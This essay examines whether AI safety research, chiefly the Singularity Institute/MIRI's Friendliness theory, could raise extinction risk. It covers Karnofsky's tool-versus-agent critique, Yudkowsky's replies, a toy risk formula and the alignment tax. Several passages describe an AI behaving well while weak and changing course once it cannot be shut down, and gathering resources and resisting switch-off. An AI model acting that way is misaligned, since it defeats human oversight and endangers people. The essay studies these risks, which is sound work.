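# Can an AI Safety Research Organisation Raise the Risk of Human Extinction?

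## The organisation, its theory and the risk

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) that does not harm people. Research on extinction starts from the possibility that machines will one day far exceed humans in intelligence. The organisations that do this research justify it by saying it makes a catastrophe less likely, but some critics, and some of the researchers themselves, have worried that it could make one more likely. A safety researcher's findings about advanced AI may help somebody build it sooner, and a warning about how powerful it will be may attract people who want that power.

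An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes much the same thing, software that can efficiently do many or even all of the cognitive tasks that people do. Around 2012 the term often meant something stronger. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique Holden Karnofsky published that year as GiveWell's co-executive director, used it for a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The difference matters little for the argument below, because its proponents expected the weaker kind of machine to turn into the stronger kind quickly.

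Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. Alignment is making the system pursue what its designers or users intend. Being able to write working software is a capability, while writing the program the user wanted, rather than one that merely passes the user's tests, is a matter of alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, leaves open whether an aligned system follows the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

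### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to an update on its mission by MIRI (2024), the founders originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, not to make AI safe. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. After the founding, Yudkowsky added a note to his early manifesto, *The Plan to Singularity*, describing a private research team designing a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself.

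Yudkowsky then re-examined the assumption about morality and decided it was wrong. MIRI says it turned to the alignment problem around 2003, though Burden et al. call the date unclear, and the institute had already published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Its early work produced no seed AI. Still, by its own later reasoning, the institute started out trying, with good intentions, to create the danger it now warns about.

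By 2011 the Singularity Institute was a small charity with a wide reach. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff that February and noted that it spent about $500,000 a year and took in $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports about 1,000 people at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and more than 100,000 visitors a month to its online forum, LessWrong. The plan also describes the institute as the only organisation then dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Luke Muehlhauser, its chief executive, told a Reddit audience in 2012 that it was "a math research institute plus an advocacy group".

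The institute soon did less advocacy. Singularity University, a separate body, took over the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January and said it suited the institute partly because of a shift towards technical research. A new organisation took over the courses in rational thinking, and by April, when MIRI (2013) set out its strategy for the year, research was the only activity left.

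### The argument in steps

Karnofsky was assessing the institute as a possible recipient of donations. He wrote out its reasoning himself, as he understood it, in six steps. They reduce to four:

1. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may create an AI vastly more intelligent than humans.
2. That AI will act to maximise some goal, and humans will not be able to stop it.
3. What humans value is a tiny part of what is possible, so unless the builders take great care, the AI's goal will be one whose pursuit wipes humanity out.
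4. A theory of how to give such an AI a safe goal must therefore exist before the first such AI does.

This is a critic's summary, but the institute's own papers bear it out. They also supply the reasons.

The expectation of vast superiority goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described what he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines, and could build a successor better still. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) thought that human-level AI might come this century and an explosion shortly afterwards. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's short public case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that every improvement helps with finding the next one, but the easy improvements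 go first. They still expected a fast explosion. They thought the missing ingredient was software, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be a glut of computers ready to run many copies of it at high speed. That view of software has held up poorly. Burden et al. trace some of the success of deep learning, the method that took over the field from 2012, to enormous increases in the computation used in training. The institute concluded that if AI could improve faster than researchers and governments could work out safety measures, those measures had to come first.

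The talk of goals comes from decision theory. A utility function U gives each possible outcome *o* a number, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given *a*. Yudkowsky and colleagues held that many kinds of AI would drift towards behaving this way. Burden et al. are less sure. They point out that humans do not obviously maximise anything, and that nobody knows whether a generally intelligent machine would have to. Karnofsky attacked the same assumption in 2012.

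Yudkowsky and colleagues think most goals would be fatal because the machine would be indifferent to people, not because it would hate them. People need scarce resources to live, and an AI might have other uses for those resources. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom give the example of a goal that looks harmless, solving the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem in mathematics. A superintelligent machine with this goal would have a reason to gather computing power and energy without limit, including resources people depend on. The same holds for almost any final goal, since having resources and staying switched on help with nearly all of them.

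In the institute's view, an AI's intelligence would not protect us from its having a dangerous goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, contradicts what the founders believed in 2000. Testing would not settle the matter either, because an AI with a dangerous goal might behave well while it was weak enough for its makers to shut down, and stop behaving well once they could not.

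The institute called an AI with safe goals a "Friendly AI", and Friendliness theory is the theory of how to make one. Yudkowsky and colleagues preferred a machine that would learn what people value, including how people would want their own values to change, to one that followed a list of rules. An AI given the explicit moral values of 1800, they pointed out, might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The harder part, mathematically, was keeping the goal fixed while the machine rewrote itself. It might make a million changes to its own code, and a single bad one could spoil the goal. They had some reason for hope, because a machine with a goal will normally avoid changes that would remove that goal, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But a machine with a bad goal would keep it just as firmly, which is why so much depends on the first system, meaning the first AI powerful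 enough that its behaviour decides whether humanity survives.

### Theory first, then the machine

Karnofsky noted two ways a finished theory could do good. Its developers could build a Friendly AI themselves, or they could pass the theory on to whoever was building AGI. In 2011 the institute leaned towards building. Its staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a project that, with the right team, might cost several million dollars a year, and that their mission was ultimately to see Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a recruiting plan from 2012, proposes finding brilliant people, keeping the most altruistic and trustworthy, trying them out for three months, and choosing the best few.

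Yudkowsky doubted that passing the theory on to other AI builders would work. In October 2013 he and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and the biophysicist Dario Amodei, in a conversation published by MIRI (2014). Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the mission was "just go do it". He had never had much hope that, thirty years later, he could approach an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and hand over results that would make its machine safe. He said a builder had to design for safety from the start. Parts of an existing AI might be reusable, but he doubted that anyone could add a Friendly design to the whole system afterwards. He accepted that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", as long as the project that did it took the danger far more seriously than any project then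 in existence.

Muehlhauser was more hesitant. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he reported that he and Yudkowsky had agreed on a compromise for the new bylaws, under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build Friendly AI itself. He hoped this last step would not be necessary, and he remarked that few people thought a non-profit research organisation had much chance of building it first.

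Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, two writers on AI risk with ties to the institute, objected in 2013 that a lead in theory gives no lead in building. The institute might understand safe goals years before anyone else and still finish behind a team that had never considered them. Building a working machine also takes engineers, computers and money, and a team that has to make its machine safe works under a constraint that its rivals can ignore. Muehlhauser came close to conceding the point that October. He told the visitors that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is nothing like what one would design with safety in mind from the start.

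Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had already raised this worry in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to be the one who built it. He also suspected that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter answered that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that you will arrive somewhere good. That is a fair reason for the institute not to launch an unsafe machine, but it does not prevent somebody else from launching one.

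Defenders of the plan had two better replies. The first was that the institute could begin the hard work long before anyone else had a reason to. But that would give it only a lead in theory, which Fox and Sotala said would not become a practical lead. The second was that a team that understood intelligence might overtake teams relying on trial and error. The record since 2012 counts against this, as the most capable systems have come from training ever larger neural networks whose makers only partly understand how they work.

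If the objection holds, the institute's theory can help only by reaching the people who do build AGI, so it matters what other knowledge reaches them with it. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that he expected about a tenth of the work to be specifying the goal and the rest to be getting everything else in the AI right, so that the goal survived self-improvement. In 2011, a forum user writing about the institute's lack of rigour had quoted him as saying that most of what one must know to build a Friendly AI is how AGI works in general. On that view, much of Friendliness theory would be useful to someone with no interest in making AI friendly. The staff Karnofsky interviewed in 2011 were wary of patents and commercial products because they saw that knowledge that helped people build AGI of any kind could work directly against their mission.

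### The question

An organisation that works on AI safety lowers existential risk if its work makes the first advanced AI system more likely to have safe goals. It may raise the risk overall if the same work makes that system arrive sooner, and if the safety research that others would have done in the lost time was worth more than the organisation's contribution. It may also raise the risk without changing when the system arrives, by steering builders towards a more dangerous kind of machine or by making them confident enough to switch on a machine they would otherwise have left off. Karnofsky claimed in 2012 that the institute's arguments, if people accepted them, would make a catastrophe more likely.

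In 2012 that was a question about one charity, and a donor could settle it in practice by giving the money to someone else. Today it bears on some of the largest companies in the world. Amodei, who asked Yudkowsky in 2013 why an AI built from opaque parts had to be dangerous, now runs Anthropic, which does safety research and also sells some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety researchers too. MIRI no longer wants anyone to build first and calls for a stop to AI development until somebody has solved alignment. At a company that builds AI, the gap that Fox and Sotala pointed to is much narrower, because the people with the theory work closely with the people building the models. A safety team there can directly influence what its employer builds, which the Singularity Institute never could. But whatever the team learns about making a model more useful can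 also go straight into the next one.

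## The argument that safety theory could only raise the risk

Karnofsky's conclusion in 2012 was conditional. If the institute's work on Friendliness theory affected the risk of human extinction one way or the other, Karnofsky wrote, it would increase it, though he thought it far more likely to have no effect. He relied on four claims:

1. A hugely powerful agent designed to be Friendly would very probably turn out as badly as one designed without any care.
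2. A tool, meaning an AI that works out what to do and displays the answer, is much safer than an agent, which goes on to do it.
3. The institute's theory is a theory for agents, and it encourages people to build them.
4. Most likely the theory will never matter to anyone who builds AGI.

If the first three are right, using the theory is harmful. He did not call this a rigorous argument, because he found the institute's arguments too vague to rebut precisely. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the complaint about tools in the second group.

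The general worry had come up a year earlier, in May 2011, when Karnofsky discussed the institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported it, and Amodei joined the call. According to the record, published with the emails that followed as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they imagined, and that the acts they thought of as defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He found "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" so vague that he doubted the terms would apply to whatever people eventually built. He did not explain how safety work could set off the bomb, but Karnofsky's critique the following year supplied a mechanism.

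### The 90% estimate

Karnofsky imagined a case very favourable to the institute. It builds a machine far more intelligent than people and writes a formal argument that the machine's goal is Friendly, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. If the institute then switched the machine on, he thought the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring was more than 90%.

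Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for that number, but he could list ways to fail. The first came from Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who noted that cryptographers, even after decades of practice, prove a scheme secure and then find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might write down their values correctly and still find that acting on them had terrible results. Or the goal might be fine but the machine's model of the world flawed, in a way that showed only after it had changed its surroundings a good deal. By the institute's own account, one small error of any of these kinds could be fatal. The plan was also complex and could not be tested and corrected first, and such plans usually fail.

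Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, suspected that Karnofsky's 90% figure rested on a caricature, in which a team proves a theorem about its machine and relies on it to keep everyone safe. If that was the plan, he said, 90% was too low, because most of the goals one could prove stable would also kill everybody. He wanted proofs only to show that the machine would keep its goal when it rewrote itself. He thought the machine was certain to fail without such a proof, but might work with one if the team had chosen the right goal. If the 90% already allowed for great care in choosing that goal, he asked how Karnofsky could possibly know. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and that the number of traps is limited. Given two hundred years and no penalty for a wrong guess, he would be "pretty relaxed" about the outcome.

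That last remark is a large concession, because the institute expected a wrong guess to have severe consequences and could not count on having two hundred years. A solution may exist because human wishes are finite, but that is weak evidence that a team would find it at the first attempt. Still, Karnofsky's number was an intuition about something nobody had tried, and Yudkowsky was right to ask where it came from.

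One commenter under the reply described how a cryptographic scheme can fail even after a hundred independent checks of its proof. For instance, the proof may ignore how long a calculation takes, while an attacker can time a real chip and work out the secret key. Another pointed out that people do prove cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software correct before relying on them, because too much is at stake for trial and error, so there was a precedent for what the institute wanted to do.

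In a discussion thread titled *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, Muehlhauser did not dispute that Friendliness was hard, but he argued that failing to try would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. He concluded that the first objection depended entirely on the second, the one about tools. Karnofsky disagreed, replying that even if tools turned out no safer, later technology might make possible safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet. But Muehlhauser's logic was right on the main point, because a 90% chance of disaster counts against the Friendly agent only if people would otherwise have done something less dangerous.

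Some participants in the thread thought a bungled attempt could be worse than no attempt. An AI indifferent to people would kill them, they argued, but one with a garbled version of human values might keep them alive in conditions worse than extinction. One commenter wrote that the easiest way to build an evil AI is to try to build a Friendly one and get the sign of something wrong. Another worried that an AI might see its makers' failed attempt to control its goals as a continuing threat. A third thought this risk barely mattered compared with everything else people might do to provoke the AI. They had no evidence of how likely any of this was.

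### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can. It scores many routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings and get another. Nothing the program maximises depends on what he does next, so tricking him would serve no purpose.

He described both kinds of AI as first calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. A tool then shows the user *A* in a form they can understand, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent executes *A*. In any program where the calculation is a separate step, the programmers can choose which instruction follows it. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this choice, so people should picture AGI as a tool by default too.

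Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the "oracles" that the institute's writers had long discussed, AIs that only answer questions. He took their oracle to be either a dangerous agent locked in a box or an agent whose goal was to answer helpfully, whereas his tool had no goal at all. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive on purpose. He argued that a tool with general intelligence could even help to solve Friendliness, because researchers could inspect its reasoning and use it to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent. Any theory worked out earlier would then be obsolete.

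In the emails with Tallinn, he called such a machine "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried about a person using it to take over the world.

Tallinn thought the arrangement was unstable. Connecting the tool to a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out each answer, would make it part of an agent. His example was a loop that queries the tool about which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competition to push people to do this, because a machine sits idle while it waits for a human to read its advice. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you manage to connect the two, which he thought would be neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

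By June 2011 Tallinn and Karnofsky had reduced their disagreement to a probability. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but perhaps close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%.

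Yudkowsky disputed the claim that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that requires their input and overlook the far larger amount that does not, and that developers usually find human advice is not worth the trouble. He added that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps.

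Yudkowsky also argued that displaying an answer is harder and more dangerous than it sounds. No program can examine every possible action, so it has to search by shortcuts, and its recommendations will depend partly on what those shortcuts make easy to find. The reasons for a recommendation may also be too complex for people to follow. The true explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, is a tree of billions of positions. A more powerful tool might print a DNA sequence and state that the resulting protein cures cancer, and no human could check. The builders would then ask for plans that people can understand, but the program would have to choose its words by predicting their effect on the reader, and that could go wrong too. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine replies that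 he will die soon whatever he does, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to be more precise. He proposed building a tool from a workable approximation of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run in full. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but it would contain no instructions for carrying the policy out. People would study the printout, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and implement the policy by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many successes.

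Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not do this. It predicts its future inputs by combining an enormous range of programs, each with its own way of representing the world, and nobody can tell what those representations refer to. Its goals are defined over its inputs, so it cannot be given a goal about the outside world, and its plans are only output signals. Even a better design would need a way to select which effects to report. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music. A machine without the information that people value music may leave that effect out, and one that lists every consequence will never finish.

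Karnofsky thought ordinary developers had often overcome these difficulties. He could not understand Google Maps's internal calculations, but he could get the information he needed from its route display. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the system that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It combined 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could explain why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers did have good ways to examine its workings, and asked for real cases in which the tool approach had failed.

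Yudkowsky showed that an AI is not safe merely because it only displays answers, but he did not show that such an AI is as dangerous as an agent. A person still has to carry out any bad plan it displays, and may notice something wrong. Karnofsky's view that tools are safer than agents therefore remained fairly plausible in 2012. His forecast that people would be content with tools was weaker, because Tallinn and Yudkowsky had both given ordinary commercial reasons why people would not be.

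### Whether the theory favoured agents, and who would use it

Karnofsky had good evidence that the institute thought in terms of agents. It hoped to build one, and it assumed in its papers that an AI would be one. When Karnofsky followed up the references he had been given, he found one in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, which was the assumption Karnofsky was questioning.

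Yudkowsky replied that tools and agents required the same expertise. An advanced tool would have a model of the world, a method of planning and some way of identifying the user and what the user wanted. Someone who understood how these go wrong in an agent would understand how they go wrong in a tool, much as an expert in optimising orange sales could also optimise banana sales. If the team decided against machines that rewrite themselves, it would drop only one part of the work. He also thought it unfair to treat tools as the obvious answer. Distinguished people had proposed many different "obvious" answers, including merging humans with machines, and tools had not been obvious to Good or to the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky.

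Muehlhauser made a similar defence. He wrote that the self-improving Friendly agent was one approach under consideration, that the team's job was to find out which approach was best, and that the team might well use tool AI in its research. That is a reasonable description of what a safety organisation should do, but it fits the institute of 2012 less well, given its hope of building a Friendly AI. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission called for stronger evidence of general competence. He still thought the institute was recommending a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

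Muehlhauser also argued that the institute's recommendations hardly mattered. Agents are powerful, so people have a motive to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

Karnofsky had already argued that a programmer greedy enough to ignore ordinary caution and unleash an agent to get ahead of rivals would also ignore Friendliness theory, since applying it would slow the project down. Stopping the seventh team would require security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents, and a theory of safe goals would not help. If he was right, the theory would mainly reach people who were already careful, and they were the most likely to have settled for a tool.

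He gave two reasons why the theory would probably not matter. First, specialised AIs would change the world, and people's ability to think about AI, long before AGI arrived, so work done now was like trying to design Facebook before the internet. Second, the distinction between intelligence and Friendliness might disappear in practice. Programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so making it more intelligent and making it behave well were more or less the same task. He thought there was over a 90% chance that "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. This estimate is separate from the 90% for a Friendly agent's failure. Tallinn replied that he gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and with that much at stake he would not wait for better tools.

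### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Four years later Karnofsky had gone from sceptic to advocate. By then he was helping to direct the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and had made AI risk one of its causes. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises his reasons, and a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the details.

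The most important reason concerned the opinions of experts more than how AI works. In 2012 he had noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, and he inferred that the experts must have strong objections they were not bothering to publish. His best guess at those objections was the difference between tools and agents, and he was encouraged that his friends in technical fields often found the idea intuitive. Then in 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular argument against it.

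The reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 changed Karnofsky's view further. He had skimmed it before publication, thought it a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it received a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in getting an AI's values right. The book's critics did not convince Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He now thought that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI.

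Karnofsky also had technical reasons. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. In 2012 he had assumed that it was generally possible to see how a program reached its answers, but deep learning and reinforcement learning made this extremely hard. He now considered the tool approach more likely to prove infeasible, though he did not rule it out.

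These reasons weaken the second of his four claims and leave the first roughly unchanged. If anything, opaque learning systems make a Friendly agent harder to get right, since a formal argument about a machine's goal is little use when nobody can find the goal in the machine. So he thought the risk of building without the theory had risen, and he reported no reason to think the institute's own plan had become safer.

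### The tool premise in a world of agents

Contributors to a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, disagreed. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but was still "extremely non-agentic", which Karnofsky's opponents had not expected. Another thought development was heading by default towards the agents MIRI had feared. He would consider himself very wrong if, in five more years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions with humans out of the loop, unless this was because people had agreed to hold back.

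AI agents that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one are now widely used. Developers build them much as Tallinn described. A language model produces text, some of which proposes an action such as running a command. A surrounding program carries out the action, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. The separation between calculating and executing that Karnofsky relied on does exist in these systems, but it has made the execution step easy to add.

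Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer has held up much better than his claim that tools are the default. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety concerns rise with an agent's autonomy, because the agent can create more processes outside the guardrails people set for it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how a small misreading of an instruction would produce only a wrong sentence in a chatbot, but can lead an agent to alter data, change permissions or start an irreversible process. It acknowledges that the findings it draws on do not establish how often this happens in real use. Its remedy is much like Karnofsky's, in that the model should only propose actions and something outside the model should authorise them.

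Some researchers still want to build the tool itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI". It argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act together, so the proposed system is designed to have no goals and very limited means. But it also acknowledges that agentic behaviour could arise unintentionally in several subtle ways, which is roughly what Yudkowsky told Karnofsky. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses Tallinn's other worry, that a system that cannot act will lose to one that can. Its predictor has no goals, and a separate program runs searches and queries databases under explicit rules that people can audit. The paper leaves a version with full agentic abilities for later work, which is a large omission because customers are now buying those abilities.

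Karnofsky had also wanted developers to experiment and correct their mistakes instead of staking everything on a theory. Companies have since done this, though with agents instead of tools, releasing one system after another and learning from each. His 90% estimate was for switching on a single all-powerful machine on the strength of a proof, which nobody has had to do, so it does not apply to a modern company's next model. It could become relevant again if a later system were so powerful that its makers got only one attempt.

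The spread of agents also weakens his third claim. He feared that the institute would steer people away from tools. Commercial demand is enough to explain why developers moved from tools to agents, and a theory that favours agents can do little harm when people are building them anyway.

### The condition as a formula

Whether an organisation's theory raises or lowers the total risk depends on how several quantities compare, and a small model makes the comparison exact. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Let

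- *r* be the risk of existential catastrophe if the first system is built without the theory,
- *s* be the risk if it is built with the theory,
- *q* be the chance that the theory decides which of these happens,
- *d* be the risk that acceleration adds when the theory does not decide it.

The total risk with the organisation at work is

(1 − *q*)(*r* + *d*) + *qs*

Without the organisation it is simply *r*. The work therefore helps only if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

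*q*(*r* + *d* − *s*) > *d*

If *r* = 30%, *s* = 15% and *d* = 2 percentage points, the theory halves the risk when somebody uses it and adds 2 percentage points, by accelerating AI development, when nobody does. It lowers the total risk only if *q*, the probability that somebody uses it, exceeds 2/17, or about 12%. At *q* = 5% the total risk is 0.95 × 32% + 0.05 × 15% = 31.15%, so the organisation has raised the risk even though its theory works. At *q* = 20% the total is 28.6%, which is below the original 30%.

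In Karnofsky's case, *s* is greater than *r*, so the theory does harm whenever it has any effect, even without acceleration. With *d* = 0, the change in risk is *q*(*s* − *r*), which is positive for every *q* above zero. Adding acceleration cannot make the theory lower the risk, because the left side of the condition is then always less than *d*. The last column below uses 90% for *s*, based on his estimate for a Friendly agent, and keeps *r* at 30%, a figure he never gave.

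| Chance *q* that the theory decides | Total risk if *s* = 15%, *d* = 2 points | Total risk if *s* = 90%, *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 30% |
| 5% | 31.15% | 33% |
| 20% | 28.6% | 42% |

He thinks the theory would most likely have no effect, which puts *q* close to zero, where the risk barely changes even in the last column. If almost nobody uses a harmful theory, funding it mostly just wastes the donor's money.

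The formula also shows how much Karnofsky's argument depended on his claim about tools. An *s* of 90% is worse than an *r* of 30% but better than an *r* of 95%, and Muehlhauser thought *r* was close to certainty. Suppose, again for illustration, that without the theory the risk is 10% if the first system is a tool and 95% if it is an agent. Then *r* depends on how likely people are to build a tool first. If *s* is 90%, Karnofsky is right as long as that chance is above about 6%. If careful work could bring *s* down to 50%, he is right only if the chance is above about 53%. In 2011 he was almost sure that the first AGI would be a tool, so his argument could hold even if he was quite wrong about Friendliness. If the first AGI were almost certain to be an agent, his argument would hold only if the theory did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

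The model treats *q* and *r* as unrelated, but Karnofsky's remark about greedy programmers gives a reason to think they are related. Suppose two builders are equally likely to finish first. One is careful and carries a 10% risk, and the other is reckless and carries 50%, so *r* averages 30%. Let *s* be 15% and *d* be zero. If each builder uses the theory 20% of the time, the total risk falls to 27%. But if the reckless builder never uses it, and the careful one uses it 40% of the time in place of a safer design, the risk rises to 31%, even though the theory is still used 20% of the time overall. The effect of a theory therefore depends on which builders use it and what they would have done without it, as well as on how often they use it.

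The model leaves out much else. It has one first system and one organisation, and it counts every existential catastrophe as equally bad, so it doesn't account for the commenters' fear of a world worse than extinction. It also leaves out the confidence that a theory might give to hesitant builders, and the possibility that a warning persuades them to stop building altogether. The term *d* also has to include whatever safety research others would have done in the time that acceleration takes away, which may be the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and a company that builds AI while studying its safety can change every term in the formula at once.

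## Two ways a theory can decide which system comes first

A theory of safe AI has no effect until another developer or the organisation that has it uses it to build a machine. In either case, the chance that the theory decides the outcome (*q* in the formula) depends mostly on how many resources it takes to use the theory and on who else is building.

### Getting other developers to use it

Developers usually have to give something up to make an AI system safer, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Alignment Tax* includes money, extra time, extra computing power and lost performance. At one extreme, it says, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. At the other, alignment takes away all of a system's performance, so developers can have an unaligned system or no useful system. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces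 the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, which are to get developers to accept it and to lower it. Researchers can lower it by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align, or by making the existing kinds easier to align.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts Karnofsky's argument that a reckless programmer would ignore Friendliness theory. The argument assumes that using the theory would be a heavy burden. It is convincing in that case, but even a reckless programmer has no reason to refuse a method that adds no burden, and he will want one that improves his product.

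Most developers will accept some delay for the sake of safety, but only up to a point. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and is willing to give up two of those months for safety. It will use a safety method that takes six weeks but not one that takes a year, however much better the longer one is. If its lead shrinks to a month, it may drop the six-week method as well.

The institute's theory looked likely to require a lot of extra work. If Yudkowsky was right to doubt that anyone could add it afterwards, a team that already had a working AI would have to start again, which is close to the most extra work a safety theory could require.

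Some developers showed early signs of listening. In the 2011 emails published by GiveWell, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". But a developer who heeds a warning may still have no theory to apply. Tallinn wanted more tools that developers could use, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut a machine down if it strayed from expected behaviour. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so long before the machines they were meant for existed.

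### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Five years later Open Philanthropy, whose executive director was Karnofsky, tried to assess whether MIRI's research was useful. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. All five came from agent foundations, a highly theoretical programme that had been MIRI's main research until then. Four were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own, which is relevant to the old problem of a machine that rewrites itself.

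Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Chris Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI asked to keep the remaining, unpublished result confidential, so it presented the result only to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, who then reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

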